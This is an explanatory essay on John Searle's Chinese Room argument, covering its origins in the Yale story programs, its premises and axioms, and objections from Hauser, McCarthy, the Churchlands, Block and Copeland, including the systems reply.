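# Searle's Chinese Room and the claim that running a program is enough for understanding

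## The Chinese Room and the claim it attacks

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980 in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, so well that people outside take his replies for a native speaker's. Searle held that the man still understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same program understands none either, because it has nothing that the man lacks. He concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding anything.

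In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against a view of artificial intelligence that he called "strong AI", which he distinguished from "weak AI". According to weak AI, the computer is "a very powerful tool" for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state their hypotheses precisely and test them. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" that literally understands things and has other cognitive states. Strong AI also holds that, because the programmed computer has cognitive states, its program is itself an explanation of how people think, not just a tool for testing explanations. Searle did not object to weak AI, at least in that article.

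### The story programs at Yale

Searle was responding most directly to a group of programs that Roger Schank, Robert Abelson and their colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. People can easily answer such questions even when the story leaves out the answer, and the Yale group wanted to know how. They proposed that people fill the gaps using "scripts", which are stored outlines of routine events such as taking a bus or eating in a restaurant.

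The program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) implemented the idea. *What Makes SAM Run?* (Lehnert, 1975) reproduced one of its stories. John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and hands him a menu. He orders lobster, gets it quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. The story never mentions eating, but SAM printed "Lobster" when asked what John ate and "Probably" when asked whether he enjoyed it.

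SAM produced such answers by matching each sentence of the story to an event in its restaurant script, then copying in the script's intervening events. This produced a causal chain in which each state makes the next action possible and each action brings about the next state. For example, SAM added eating to the chain because it comes between ordering and tipping in the script. For some "why" questions, SAM used a small hierarchy of goals, with eating at the top and steps such as being seated, ordering, paying and leaving below. When asked why John paid the bill, it found no later goal on the level above, so it moved to the next goal on the same level and printed "So he could leave."

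Other rules made the answers sound natural. When someone asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, SAM printed that the hostess did. In the script, someone always hands over a menu, but who does so can vary, and Lehnert had SAM focus on the variable part when answering. If the waiter drops a hamburger on the floor and John eats it anyway, a good answer to "why?" needs knowledge from outside the script. Lehnert described the general problem of recognising and explaining odd events as far from solved.

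The Yale researchers used the word "understand" freely. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), Schank and Abelson wrote that SAM "is capable of using scripts to understand". In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, they remarked that if all stories were built from scripts, SAM could understand any story for which it had the knowledge.

Searle explained the programs with a restaurant example of his own. A man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat it? Anyone would say no. If instead the hamburger pleases him and he leaves the waitress a large tip, anyone would say yes, although neither story settles the matter in words. Schank's machines could give the expected answers. Partisans of Strong AI, according to Searle, went on to make two claims about this performance:

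- the machine literally understands the story and provides the answers;
- what the machine and its program do explains how human beings understand stories and answer questions about them.

Searle added in a note that he was not attributing these claims to Schank himself. He cited a plain statement of the view by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as human cognition. He thought his argument did not depend on how Schank's programs worked, and he meant it to cover any computer simulation of human mental life.

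### Inside the room

Searle tested a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. He therefore imagined himself in the computer's place. In the scenario, he is alone in a locked room and knows so little Chinese that he might not be able to tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles.

People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which connect its symbols to the first two batches and specify which Chinese symbols he should hand back in response to which shapes. He understands the rules because English is his native language. He can identify the Chinese symbols only by their shapes, which is all Searle means by calling them "formal".

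Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the English rules "the program" and what he hands back "answers to the questions". These are the working parts of a Yale story program like SAM, so he is running such a program by hand, on text in a language he cannot read.

Searle then supposes that the same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. In time, he becomes so quick with the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside the room can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. His English answers are just as good, because he is a native English speaker, but he understands only the English. Where the Chinese is concerned, he writes, "I simply behave like a computer", following the rules with no idea what the words mean.

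Searle used this to answer each of the claims made for Schank's programs. He has the inputs, the outputs and any program one likes, yet he understands none of the Chinese stories. A computer running the program has nothing more than he has, so it does not understand them either. Against the claim that the program explains human understanding, he argued that it runs in the room without any understanding, so it cannot be sufficient for understanding. He left open the empirical possibility that a program is part of what happens when people understand a story, but said that nobody had yet given the slightest reason to believe it.

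Searle expected critics to reply that understanding comes in degrees, and he agreed. He understood stories in English well, stories in French less well, stories in German even less well, and stories in Chinese not at all. But he needed only the clear cases at either end for his argument. People do say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but Searle considered this a metaphor that extends human purposes to human tools. He held that the computer, like his car and his adding machine, literally understands nothing.

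The idea of a person standing in for a computer predates Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* traces it to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine" for chess, a list of simple instructions that a person could follow without knowing the game. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours and learn the next day that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) proposed a related thought experiment much earlier. He imagined a thinking machine as large as a mill and argued that a visitor walking inside would find only parts pushing on other parts. Searle's room most closely resembles Turing's paper machine, but Searle added an operator who can compare following the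 rules with using his own language.

### Algorithms, programs and meaning

An algorithm is a step-by-step mechanical procedure for getting from given data to an answer. The usual way to make this definition exact is with a Turing machine, an imaginary device that Turing devised in the 1930s. Penrose (1990) describes it in a summary of his book *The Emperor's New Mind*. The machine has a finite number of internal states, a fixed list of instructions, and an endless tape marked with 0s and 1s. At each step it reads one mark. That mark and the machine's current state determine whether it changes the mark, which way it moves along the tape, and which state it enters next. It runs until it reaches an instruction to halt. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all mathematicians accept, a Turing machine can carry out any computation on finite, discrete quantities.

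A universal Turing machine is a single machine that can imitate all the others. Give every Turing machine a number, and write T*ₙ* for the machine with number *n*. The universal machine U takes *n* followed by some data *p*, and ends with the result that T*ₙ* would have reached from *p* alone:

U(*n*, *p*) = T*ₙ*(*p*)

The number *n* here serves as a program, which is an algorithm written for some machine. Modern general-purpose computers are in effect universal machines, so with suitable software any of them can do the work of any other. This is one source of the idea that hardware does not matter to the mind. It is also why a man with a rulebook and enough paper can stand in for a computer. To enact, implement or instantiate a program is to carry it out in some physical process.

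Functionalism is the philosophical theory closest to Strong AI. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, regardless of what material fills that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the analogy of a doorstop, which can be made of wood or iron as long as it holds a door. In the computational version of functionalism, the roles that matter are roles in processing information, so a computer could fill them as well as a brain could.

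In this debate, syntax covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them by shape alone. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. A machine that prints "4" whenever someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" gets the syntax right, but Searle denied that the "4" means anything to the machine.

Intentionality is the property some mental states have of being about something. It has no special link with intending to do things. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, but a vague anxiety with no object is not about anything, so Searle did not count it as intentional. Philosophers also distinguish original intentionality, which a thing has in its own right, from derived intentionality, which a road sign gets from the people who put it up and read it. According to Searle, any intentionality computers appear to have is derived and exists only in the minds of their programmers and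 users.

### Penrose's wording

Roger Penrose, a mathematician at Oxford, treats strong AI, the view Searle attacks, as another name for functionalism. He describes it as the claim that it is "merely the enaction of a (sufficiently elaborate) algorithm that evokes mental qualities". He counts consciousness among those qualities, along with understanding and intentionality, whereas Searle's 1980 article deals mainly with understanding and intentionality.

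Penrose found the Chinese Room "quite persuasive" for programs as simple as Schank's but "by no means conclusive", especially for the vastly more complicated programs that consciousness might require. He suggested that nothing mental may happen below some critical level of complication. He also saw no logical reason why a person carrying out an algorithm should notice any awareness the algorithm had. He complained that the advocates of Strong AI had never properly explained what it means to implement an algorithm physically.

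Penrose's case against Strong AI differed from Searle's. Searle accepted that a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does, and denied only that the simulation would have the brain's mental states. Penrose argued that conscious thinking is not algorithmic and that it draws on physics no computer can properly simulate.

### What Searle does not deny

Searle used the Chinese Room to argue that nothing could think or understand solely because it is a computer with the right program. He believed that machines can think, although readers often take the argument to show that they cannot. He answered "obviously, yes" to the question of whether a machine could think, because human beings are machines of just that kind. He held that an artificial machine could think too if its makers reproduced whatever in the brain causes thought, and that some chemistry unlike ours might serve.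 He even accepted that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" covers anything that can correctly be described as running a program, because people fit that description.

Searle did not deny that computers can behave intelligently either. His thought experiment assumes a program whose answers match a native speaker's. Such a program would pass the test Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine counts as intelligent if it can pass for a human in typed conversation. An impressive performance is therefore not a counterexample to Searle, who argued that such a performance could occur without understanding.

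### From 1980 to 2025

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed Searle's article with comments from 27 researchers and his replies. He presented the argument again in his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, this time as a short derivation from stated premises. *Scientific American* brought it to general readers in January 1990, when it paired an article by Searle with a response from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. Penrose's summary appeared the same year, and an exchange between Searle and the philosopher Jerry Fodor followed in 1991. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Pat Hayes had by then defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle.

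Searle restated the argument for decades, and his presentation of it changed. A 1999 version replaces the batches of writing with boxes of symbols and a book of instructions, which is the form most people now know. By 2010 he was saying he had shown that a program is insufficient "for consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the original argument does not directly support this shift from understanding to consciousness, since someone might hold that a program could produce understanding without consciousness.

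Searle died on 17 September 2025, aged 93. The next month, Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who had often interviewed him for the series *Closer To Truth*, published a memoir, *John Searle (1932-2025)* (2025). A news item, Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025), summed up the thought experiment as an argument that AI could never be conscious. Searle's 1980 thesis was much narrower. He argued that running a program is not enough by itself for understanding, but left open whether an artificial machine with the right causal powers could understand.

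## Searle's argument, premise by premise

Searle defended this thesis with two arguments that depend on different premises, so an objection to one may not affect the other. In 1980 he used the room as a counterexample, a case in which someone runs the program without understanding. Beginning in 1984, he also derived the thesis from general statements about programs and minds, which he called axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* treats the thought experiment and the derivation separately. The philosopher Larry Hauser does the same in *Searle's Chinese Box* (1997) and attacks both.

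### The counterexample

Let P be a program that produces a native speaker's answers in Chinese. The counterexample then has four steps:

1. If enacting P is sufficient for understanding Chinese, then anyone or anything that enacts P understands Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, enacts P.
3. Searle, in the room, does not understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, enacting P is not sufficient for understanding Chinese.

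The argument is valid, so nobody can consistently accept the three premises and reject the conclusion. The same reasoning shows that being a bird is not sufficient for flying, because penguins are birds and cannot fly. Step 1 only spells out what "sufficient" means, so critics have to deny step 2 or step 3.

P can be any program because, as Searle argued in 1980, a person could follow whatever formal principles programmers put into a computer without understanding anything.

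The conclusion is about P, not any particular computer. If some computer running P understands Chinese, step 4 implies only that something besides running P must help explain why. To conclude that the computer understands nothing, Searle needs the further premise that the computer has nothing relevant that he lacks in the room.

Hauser rejects step 2 because he doubts that any person could carry out such a program. With paper and pencil, the man would be far too slow to hold a conversation. If he memorised the rules, he would work faster, but his mistakes would almost certainly turn the output into garbage. Jeffrey Whitmer, a defender of Searle, assumes in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain* that the man is as fast and as clever as the program requires, because speed should make no difference to whether he understands.

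This dispute depends on whether Strong AI is the claim that the right program guarantees understanding in every conceivable circumstance, or only under the actual laws of nature. A conceivable counterexample is enough to refute the first claim, as Hauser concedes in a note, but a clerk who could not exist under the laws of nature does not refute the second. Searle had the first, stronger claim in mind, since he took his opponents to believe that running the right program is all there is to thinking.

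Step 3 seemed obvious to Searle, but Hauser objects that the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it. All the outside evidence suggests that he understands, and only his own report suggests that he does not. Functionalists and behaviourists do not give such reports priority, so Hauser thinks that Searle assumes their theories are false when he trusts the man's report. Hauser also cites the Wrens, women in the British naval service who deciphered German messages during the Second World War by following procedures that Turing had devised, without knowing what the work was for. Turing conjectured that they were doing something intellectual without being aware of it.

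The Wrens are weak evidence against step 3, because a person can decipher a message without understanding what it means. Some of the outside evidence also counts against Hauser. The man cannot say in English what the Chinese stories are about, and he does not know that any of the symbols refers to a hamburger. An observer would discover this by asking him, without relying on his inner feelings. Step 3 is therefore fairly secure as a claim about the man, but it does not settle whether a larger system that includes him understands Chinese.

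### The axioms

The derivation grew out of an earlier summary, which Whitmer quotes from Searle's review "The Myth of the Computer". There Searle simply stated as one of his premises that programs by themselves are never sufficient to produce mental states, and Whitmer took the 1980 article to supply the support for it. In the later derivation this claim became a conclusion. Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, his 1990 article for *Scientific American*, set it out as follows:

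1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore, programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

Searle based axiom 1 on the definition of a program as a set of exact rules for handling symbols, which can stand for anything the user likes.

Axiom 2 is the claim that thoughts are about things. When Searle thinks about the last presidential election, certain words go through his mind, and they are about the election because he attaches meanings to them. In 1980 he had contrasted a belief's content with its form. The belief that it is raining is defined by its content, which includes the conditions under which it would be true. It has no particular form, since people can express it in any number of languages. The axiom doesn't need the word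 "human", and Hauser drops it, because the question is whether computers have minds of any kind.

In axiom 3, Searle denies both that meaning is nothing but symbol handling ("constitutive of") and that symbol handling always brings meaning with it ("sufficient for"). He also added a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, but used it only to draw further conclusions about brains and artificial brains.

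### Whether the derivation is valid

Taken at face value, the three axioms do not entail the conclusion. An argument about whales has the same outward form:

1. Whales are animals.
2. Mammals have backbones.
3. Being an animal is not sufficient for having a backbone.
4. Therefore, being a whale is not sufficient for being a mammal.

The premises are true and the conclusion is false. The third premise is true because of animals such as worms, which are not whales. Hauser found the same gap when he translated Searle's derivation into elementary logic, where axiom 3 becomes the claim that some formal things lack meaning. This is true of the uninterpreted symbol systems taught in logic classes, but those systems are not programs, so every program of the right kind could still have meaning.

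Searle evidently intended something stronger. A whale has many features besides being an animal, and some of them guarantee a backbone, but he thought that a program is purely formal and so has no further features that could guarantee meaning. In a 1989 reply, which Hauser cites, he explained his conclusion as the claim that it is possible for something to have the program and yet have no mind.

Hauser builds both points into a second version. Let P be the property of being the right program, M the property of having a mind, and S the property of having semantics. The derivation becomes:

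1. P is a purely formal property.
2. Necessarily, whatever has M has S.
3. For every purely formal property F, it is not necessary that whatever has F has S.
4. Therefore, it is not necessary that whatever has P has M.

This version is valid. If the conclusion were false, whatever has P would necessarily have M and so, by premise 2, would necessarily have S. But P is purely formal, and by premise 3 no purely formal property necessarily brings S with it. A critic therefore has to reject a premise. Few people would deny premise 2, that minds have contents, but the Churchlands challenge premise 3 and Hauser challenges premise 1.

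### What the room is there to support

Searle introduced axiom 3 as what the Chinese Room had demonstrated. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in their companion article in *Scientific American*, *Could a Machine Think?*, also treat the room as an attempt to support that axiom in particular. The other two axioms do not depend on the room. Axiom 1 comes from the definition of a program, and Searle called axiom 2 a reminder of an obvious fact. The English stories in the 1980 version do illustrate axiom 2, because the man knows what the English words mean and so has something to compare with the Chinese.

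Hauser points out that if the Chinese Room thought experiment works, it makes axioms 1 and 3 unnecessary. The man is already running a program, so his failure to grasp any meaning would show directly that programs are not sufficient for semantics. Combined with the premise that minds have semantics, this would imply that programs are not sufficient for minds. Yet when critics questioned the thought experiment, Searle replied in his 1992 book that it rested on the logical truth expressed in axiom 3. Hauser concludes that the reasoning is circular, because the experiment and the derivation each depend on the other for support.

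The circularity appears even in Searle's shortest statement of the argument. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he writes that programs are purely formal and minds have intrinsic content, so "it follows immediately" that a program cannot by itself constitute a mind. He leaves axiom 3 out of this inference. He then says that formal syntax does not guarantee mental contents, and cites the Chinese Room as having shown this.

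The derivation would still be useful, because the counterexample concerns only the understanding of Chinese, whereas axiom 3 would extend the result to beliefs, desires and every other mental state with content. But axiom 3 can do this only if Searle has grounds for it besides the Chinese room.

### A rulebook with two meanings

Searle's other argument for axiom 3 is that people can interpret the same symbols in unlimited ways. He imagines growing bored in the room and deciding to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game. Someone looking in through the window interprets them as stock-market predictions. Searle asks whether the system is now "giving off" a Chinese semantics, a chess semantics or both, and answers that the symbols have no semantics of their own.

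A rulebook with four rules makes the point exact. A clerk receives cards bearing three invented signs and hands back one sign, using the rules in the left-hand column. The other columns give two interpretations. In the first, ▲ means "true", ● means "false" and ◆ means "and". In the second, ▲ means "false", ● means "true" and ◆ means "or" (one or the other or both).

| Rule | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
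|---|---|---|
| For ▲ ◆ ▲, return ▲ | "True and true" is true | "False or false" is false |
| For ▲ ◆ ●, return ● | "True and false" is false | "False or true" is true |
| For ● ◆ ▲, return ● | "False and true" is false | "True or false" is true |
| For ● ◆ ●, return ● | "False and false" is false | "True or true" is true |

The clerk's answers are correct under both interpretations, even though ● means "false" in one and "true" in the other. Practice does not help him choose between them. He could work from left to right along a string of a million signs, and every answer would still be correct under both.

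The example proves that following a set of rules perfectly does not always determine what the symbols mean. If the people who wrote the cards meant "and", that meaning comes from something other than these four rules. The example supports axiom 3 to that extent.

But the example leaves open whether some other set of rules could settle a meaning. Four rules for three signs impose very few constraints, and a program that could converse in Chinese would impose far more. The example also does not show that the signs are meaningless. The two interpretations share a structure, and a critic could say that the rules fix this structure while leaving the rest of the meaning open.

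### McCarthy's objection

In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, John McCarthy (1990), one of the founders of AI research, argued that Searle had made a false claim about real texts, because nobody can reinterpret a long Chinese conversation as a stock-market prediction. He drew on experience with ciphers. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter stands for another letter throughout the message. A very short message may have several solutions, but McCarthy said that an English message longer than about 20 letters generally has only one. Cryptographers call this length the unicity distance. He expected it to be longer for Chinese, but surely no more than a few hundred characters.

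He illustrated the reason with the Chinese character for "dog". Suppose someone reads it as "IBM" and finds meanings for the other characters that turn the first sentence into a stock-market prediction. When the character appears again, it must still mean "IBM", and the first sentence has also restricted what the characters around it can mean. Each new sentence adds restrictions, and soon the alternative reading no longer works.

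McCarthy admitted that one could invent a language in which the whole conversation was a stock-market prediction. But the theory of algorithmic complexity, which measures how long a description has to be, implies that the rules of this language would almost certainly be as long as the conversation and would grow with it, so nobody could learn the language. McCarthy thought that children can learn their first language only because what they hear does not have many equally good interpretations. He challenged Searle to take a page of conversation from a Chinese novel and devise a pseudo-Chinese in which the page is a stock-market prediction.

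McCarthy applied the same reasoning to the inside of a machine. Suppose a scientist matches structures in a program's memory with beliefs and goals, and can then explain most of the program's behaviour by assuming that it does what it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy thought it very unlikely that a very different set of beliefs and goals would fit equally well, about as unlikely as all the air in a room collecting at one end. He considered it optional to say that the program "really has" these beliefs, but held that people have no better basis for attributing mental states to each other.

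McCarthy's argument undermines Searle's claim that the available interpretations are unlimited, at least if an interpretation has to be shorter than the text it interprets. It also casts doubt on Searle's remark that the man has no way to learn what the symbols mean. In a draft of the letter, McCarthy guessed that a linguist with only a Chinese novel could work out most of the words in a year or two. The man in the room handles plenty of Chinese and might do the same.

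But the objection does not refute axiom 3. A codebreaker already understands a language and knows what people write about. His success shows that the text contains enough pattern for someone like him to recover its meaning, not that the meaning is present for a device that merely processes the text. A man who worked out the Chinese in this way would be doing more than his rulebook requires. Length alone also does not rule out rival interpretations, as the rulebook for ▲ and ● shows. McCarthy's result depends on the redundancy of natural languages, in which words keep recurring in new combinations. Searle does lose an easy argument for his axiom, though, because he can no longer assume that a program rich enough for conversation is as open to reinterpretation as a handful of signs.

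Hauser raises a different difficulty, which is that rival interpretations threaten human language too, as the philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued. A theorem of logic, the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, implies that a formal theory about any subject can also be read as a theory about whole numbers. Hauser gives the example of a cherry farmer who uses a spreadsheet. In practice nobody doubts that "cherry" refers to cherries in both the farmer's speech and the spreadsheet, and the philosophical doubts apply equally to both. If multiple interpretations showed that the spreadsheet had no meaning, they would show that the farmer's words had none either. Searle would answer that the farmer knows what he means. But that answer relies on a claim about minds, which the possibility of reinterpreting symbols does not establish.

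### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland argue that axiom 3 begs the question. Classical AI researchers were betting that the right arrangement of symbol processing, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the same cognitive states that people have, and assuming axiom 3 means assuming they were wrong. The Churchlands estimate that the axiom carries "90 percent of the weight" of the conclusion, which it closely resembles.

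To show how such an axiom can mislead, they construct a parallel argument from the history of physics. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. An opponent might have answered him like this:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. Light is essentially luminous.
3. Forces alone neither make up luminance nor guarantee it.
4. Therefore, electricity and magnetism neither make up light nor guarantee it.

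To support the third premise, the opponent describes a man in a dark room who pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous, yet it is pitch-black. Maxwell could reply that the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and that the waves are too long and too weak for human eyes to see. This reply is correct, but in the 1860s it would have sounded like an excuse. The Churchlands conclude that the dark room reveals nothing about the nature of light, and that only research could have settled the question. They think the Chinese Room likewise relies on people's ignorance of how meaning arises.

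The Churchlands do not believe that the Chinese Room understands Chinese, and they expected classical AI to fail for other reasons, such as its poor performance on tasks that brains do quickly. They object only to Searle's claim to know in advance that no symbol processing could be enough for understanding. Because they agree with him about the room, they must accept that the program running there is not enough. But the same conclusion holds for all programs only if no difference between programs could change it, and they think Searle has no right to assume this.

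Searle replied that the analogy fails because the explanation of light is causal throughout. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and scientists could discover that light is one of them. Symbols considered purely as symbols have no effects except to bring about the next step of a running program, so there are no hidden powers of 0s and 1s for research to uncover. If the Churchlands mean syntax in the abstract, Searle argued, it has no physical powers and the analogy fails. If they mean the physics of the machine, the analogy holds, but it does not help Strong AI, according to which the physics is irrelevant.

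He also denied that he was begging the question, because he regarded axiom 3 as a logical truth. Whether it is one depends on what "formal" means. In 1980, Searle called symbols formal because he could identify them by their shapes. In this sense, axiom 1 is hard to dispute, but axiom 3 is not true by definition. Two descriptions can differ in meaning even though anything that fits the first must also fit the second. For example, on a flat surface, every figure with three straight sides has angles that add up to 180 degrees.

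In 1990, Searle described formal elements as having no intrinsic meaning. This makes axiom 3 true by definition, or very nearly so, but it turns axiom 1 into the claim that programs have no intrinsic meaning, which his opponents deny. The derivation must use "formal" in the same sense throughout, and in either sense one of its axioms needs an argument. The Churchlands are therefore right that Searle cannot settle the matter by definition. However, their luminous room example does not show that symbol processing is enough for meaning, and it does not refute step 3 of the counterexample.

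### "Formal" and "by itself"

Hauser attacks axiom 1 instead. He points out that even the most committed believers in Strong AI expect a program to think only when it is running, not while it is stored on a disk. The stored and running copies have the same syntax, but they differ physically, in a way that involves change over time. A running program is therefore not purely formal, so axiom 1 is true only of the program's text.

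This is a serious problem for the derivation but not for the counterexample, because the man in the room is carrying out the rules one after another, unlike a stored text. Searle had also considered programs as they run in 1980, when he allowed the formalism one causal power, to produce its next stage. He could repair the derivation by replacing axiom 3 with the claim that syntax is insufficient for semantics even when a machine runs it. But this claim is plainly not a definitional truth, so he would need the room to support it, and the derivation would then be no more secure than the counterexample.

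The Churchlands do not dispute axiom 1, but they hold that Searle's argument does not apply to artificial neural networks, in which many simple units pass signals to one another along connections of different strengths. Their reason is that such a network turns one pattern of activity into another without applying rules to symbols. Searle answered that an ordinary serial computer can compute any function that a parallel network can, and that researchers usually ran their networks on such computers. His answer works if the mental states are supposed to come from the computation alone. It does not work against someone who thinks the network's physical arrangement also matters, but that person has already given up Strong AI.

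By "by itself," Searle meant that running the program is not enough for understanding, whatever runs it. His conclusion would be trivial if it covered only programs that aren't running, since every program needs at least a machine and power to do anything. It is substantial because it denies a view he attributed to his opponents, that even a system made of beer cans or toilet paper must have thoughts if it implements the right program with the right inputs and outputs.

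In its valid form, the derivation denies only that running a program necessarily produces understanding. Running a program might still in fact produce it in the machines people build. Hauser compares this to killing a person "just by" beheading them, which is possible although beheading does not guarantee death in every conceivable world. Searle similarly conceded that a computer might conceivably give off consciousness as it gives off heat. He added that no adherent of Strong AI would want to defend this possibility, because the consciousness would come from the machine's physical features and not from its program. His reply assumes that these are the only two possible sources. A running program also organises a machine's causes and effects, and a defender of Strong AI could hold that this organisation is what matters.

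## Whether something other than the man understands Chinese

The man's ignorance of Chinese counts against Strong AI only if he is the one who should understand it. According to Strong AI, whatever runs the right program understands, but its supporters have not always agreed on what that thing is. Schank, for example, attributed understanding to his group's computer in the title of a 1978 paper but to the program SAM in the text, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Candidates other than the man include the whole arrangement of man, books and paper, and a new mind that the activity somehow creates. Searle's conclusion requires that none of them understands Chinese.

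### The systems reply

According to an objection Searle called the systems reply, the man does not understand the story, but the larger system he is part of does. That system also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stored Chinese symbols.

Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, describes how the parts would work together. A blackboard on the wall shows a number, say 17. When a slip of paper comes under the door, the man takes book 17 from the library and looks up the combination of squiggles on the slip and marks on his scratch pad. The book lists what to change on the pad, what to write on the reply, and the next number for the board, say 193. The man does the job of a computer's central processing unit (CPU), the component that carries out instructions. In a real computer the CPU is one chip among many, and people who believe computers can think do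 not expect that chip to think by itself.

Block divides the systems reply into a negative claim, that Searle's inference from the man to the whole system is invalid, and a positive claim, that the whole system does understand Chinese. The inference is invalid in the same way as concluding that Bill's company has never sold uranium to North Korea because Bill has never done so.

Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, defends only the negative half of the systems reply, using a similar example about a cleaner whose company exports pyjamas. He does not claim that the system understands, and he thinks that a system running SAM would not. He therefore avoids Searle's charge that the systems reply begs the question by insisting without argument that the system must understand. Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, makes the same complaint about the usual versions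 of the reply. The complaint is fair if a critic uses the claim that the system understands to refute Searle. But Searle is offering a proof, and a critic can show that its conclusion does not follow without showing that it is false.

Searle also thought it absurd to claim that the whole system understands Chinese. He could not see how "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper" might understand anything when the person alone did not. He later said that the bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that nobody had said they did. Supporters of the systems reply credit understanding to the whole system, not to the man inside it.

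David Cole, another philosopher, tried to make the idea seem less absurd. In his thought experiment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, each of his neurons is conscious and aware of squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understands English, and they would be wrong. The example shows that a component can be in a poor position to judge whether the whole understands, but not that the room understands, because people already know that Cole understands English and have no such independent knowledge about the room.

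### Memorising the rules

Searle's main answer was to imagine the man memorising the ledger and all the stored symbols, and doing every calculation in his head. The man could then work outdoors. He would still understand no Chinese, and Searle argued that the system could not understand any either, because "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

Copeland accepts that this version of the argument is valid, but only with two extra premises. In outline, it runs:

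1. The man does not understand Chinese.
2. The system is part of the man.
3. If a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it.
4. Therefore, the system does not understand Chinese.

Copeland calls premise 3 the "Part-Of" principle and notes that Searle never argues for it. The principle is false in general, since a man cannot fit inside a shoebox but his hand can. Digestion does seem to obey it, because anyone whose stomach can digest pizza can digest pizza. Since the principle holds only for some abilities, Searle needs a reason to think that understanding is one of them.

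Copeland offers a counterexample closer to Searle's case. He imagines AI researchers who wire a man's brain to a keyboard and screen and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without harming any of his faculties. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the branch of logic that deals with past and future. The man sees the formulas on the screen but doesn't understand them. A part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

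Searle could insist that the man can prove the theorems because a part of him does. But then the man's sincere denial would be no evidence that he can't, and Searle relies on the same kind of denial to establish that the man in the room understands no Chinese. Searle would do better to say that the patch of cortex only handles symbols and so does not prove anything in the sense that involves understanding. This answer protects the principle from the example, but it assumes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding, which is what the Chinese Room is supposed to establish.

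Searle also cannot easily object that parts of people are not the kind of thing that can understand. When Dennett claimed that he understands English and his brain does not, Searle disagreed and saw nothing odd in saying that his own brain understands English. Copeland concludes that the principle fails whenever part of a person has an ability and its results pass directly into the outside world. The memorised program does not quite fit this description, because the man consciously carries out each step and speaks the replies himself. Even so, he is not aware of what the replies are about.

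Premise 2 has its own problem, because "the man" can mean either a human body with everything in its brain or the English speaker who answers when someone asks him whether he understands. Searle needs both premises to be true of the same man, but on either reading one of them is open to dispute. If "the man" means the body, the memorised system is certainly part of him, but the English speaker's denial does not show that nothing in the body understands Chinese, so premise 1 is in doubt. If "the man" means the English speaker, his denial settles premise 1, but premise 2 is in doubt because the system may only share his brain without being part of him.

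### Two systems in one body

Block develops this possibility by imagining that you have a job running the memorised program from nine to five on weekdays. At work, you concentrate on following the instructions and do not try to work out what anyone is saying. If someone speaks to you in English, you respond as the program dictates, perhaps by asking them in Chinese to speak Chinese. At five o'clock you stop, and then you react to Chinese like any other English speaker who has never learned it.

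On Block's account, your body now houses an English system and a Chinese system, and the English system implements the Chinese one. The Chinese system therefore depends on the English system, but not the reverse. If you quit the job to become a magician, the Chinese system disappears. The Chinese system can also decide to become a magician, but it can't act on its plans between five o'clock, when you stop work, and your return. You are unaware of its thoughts, but Block denies that this shows it has none, since in real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of the others.

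Searle had anticipated the suggestion that there are two subsystems, and thought them nothing alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one, according to Searle, knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the English speaker knows while he follows the rules, which does not settle the point in dispute, whether the Chinese system knows what its word for hamburgers means.

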